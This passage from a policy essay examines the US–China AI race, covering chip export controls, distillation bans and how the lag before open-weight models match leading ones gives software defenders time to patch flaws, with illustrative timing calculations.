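Chinese officials and state media also saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Stan reports that Beijing called it a Cold War script. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes the proposed restrictions to Anthropic's fear of competition, and the Chinese experts Qi quotes think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. These outlets speak for the Chinese state, so their objections are to be expected. Still,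 Amodei asked for China's cooperation and for limits on its chips in the same essay, and it is easy to see why Chinese readers noticed the second request more.

People disagree about whether chip limits make a deal more or less likely. Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. Bauschard fears the opposite, because if China's leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before that happened. Bauschard also questions what counts as a lead, since one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and drones.

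There has been a little cooperation. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement on speed would need at least this much communication, though a hotline alone doesn't slow anyone down.

### The lag as time to prepare

Even if a lead is too short to solve alignment, it can give defenders time to fix a lot of software, provided the leading developer shares its model with them first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

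This protection weakens once an open-weight model can turn published security fixes into working attacks, as one did in Epoch AI's October study. Before such a model is public, the lag gives defenders months to look for flaws. Afterwards, attackers can also use each new fix to find the flaw it repairs, and users may have only days or weeks to install the fix. A lag of several months in the next generation of models does not protect someone who is still running last month's software.

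Slowing down affects this head start in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and, at full speed, would reach a new hacking skill in another four months. Suppose also that it gives defenders access at once and that the follower publishes its weights as soon as it has the same skill. The simple formula's assumptions then give:

| | Defenders get access | Anyone can download it | Head start |
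|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at full speed | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 months |
| Leader at half speed, follower copies nothing | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Leader at half speed, half of follower's progress copied | Month 8 | Month 10.7 | 2.7 months |

If the follower copies nothing, slowing down only deprives defenders of their early access to the model. If it copies half, defenders still have less time with the model, but attackers get it almost three months later. That delay is useful for work that doesn't require the new model, such as replacing old systems or getting updates to users faster, but less useful for finding flaws that only the new model can find. A company that slows down for safety should therefore consider which of these two kinds of preparation is behind.

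### Making the lag longer

Anthropic and others want to lengthen the lag. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping large-scale distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* lists the measures: tighter control of chips and cloud access to them, a law against distillation, and support for exports of American AI infrastructure. That lead would cover the extra year or two in Amodei's essay even if followers copied nothing.

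Chip controls slow the part of a follower's progress that doesn't depend on the leader, so they would help even if copying continued. But the lag fell to a few months while controls were already in force, and Anthropic itself complains that Chinese companies evade them. The forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes that governments can enforce the rules much better than they have so far.

The effect of stopping distillation depends on whether followers can replace the progress they lose. Suppose copying provides half of a follower's progress and a ban ends all of it. If the follower can't replace that half, it drops to half speed, and a leader that also slows to half speed keeps its four-month lead indefinitely. If the follower replaces it with its own research, it no longer depends on the leader and catches up with the slowed leader in eight months instead of 16. A ban that mainly leads followers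 to do their own research would make a later slowdown harder.

Enforcement would also be difficult, since the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Followers could still learn from open models.

These measures would protect the leaders' revenue as well as their lead, which helps explain the bitter argument over open models in July. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that supporters of open models blamed the leading American companies, especially Anthropic, for pushing the government towards closed ones. Amodei replied that he opposed chip sales to China but did not oppose open models. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks and called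 for a crackdown on distillation, but said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

That defence is fair but incomplete. Chip controls and a distillation law would still let anyone publish weights, but the public would have weaker open models than it otherwise would, and some people think this is the greater danger. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who fears a future in which a few technology companies control the most advanced AI and everyone else has only weak versions. Liu wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

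Liu also describes the race from a follower's side. He expects AI to match his work within a year, but sees no point in holding back because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. American officials reason the same way about China. This reasoning is correct for one engineer or company whose restraint changes nothing, but it fails if enough of them can stop together.

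The case for openness is strongest where the danger comes from concentrated power, because wide access keeps any single company from controlling the best models. It is weaker for hacking and biological weapons, where one careless or malicious user could cause serious harm and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Waiting to publish until defenders have prepared would reduce the risk of misuse while still guarding against concentrated power, but only if the developers of the best open models agreed to wait.

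An American ban on publishing weights wouldn't change the lag between closed and open models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Amazon and Meta stopped publishing theirs, companies that wanted to run an open model would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one.
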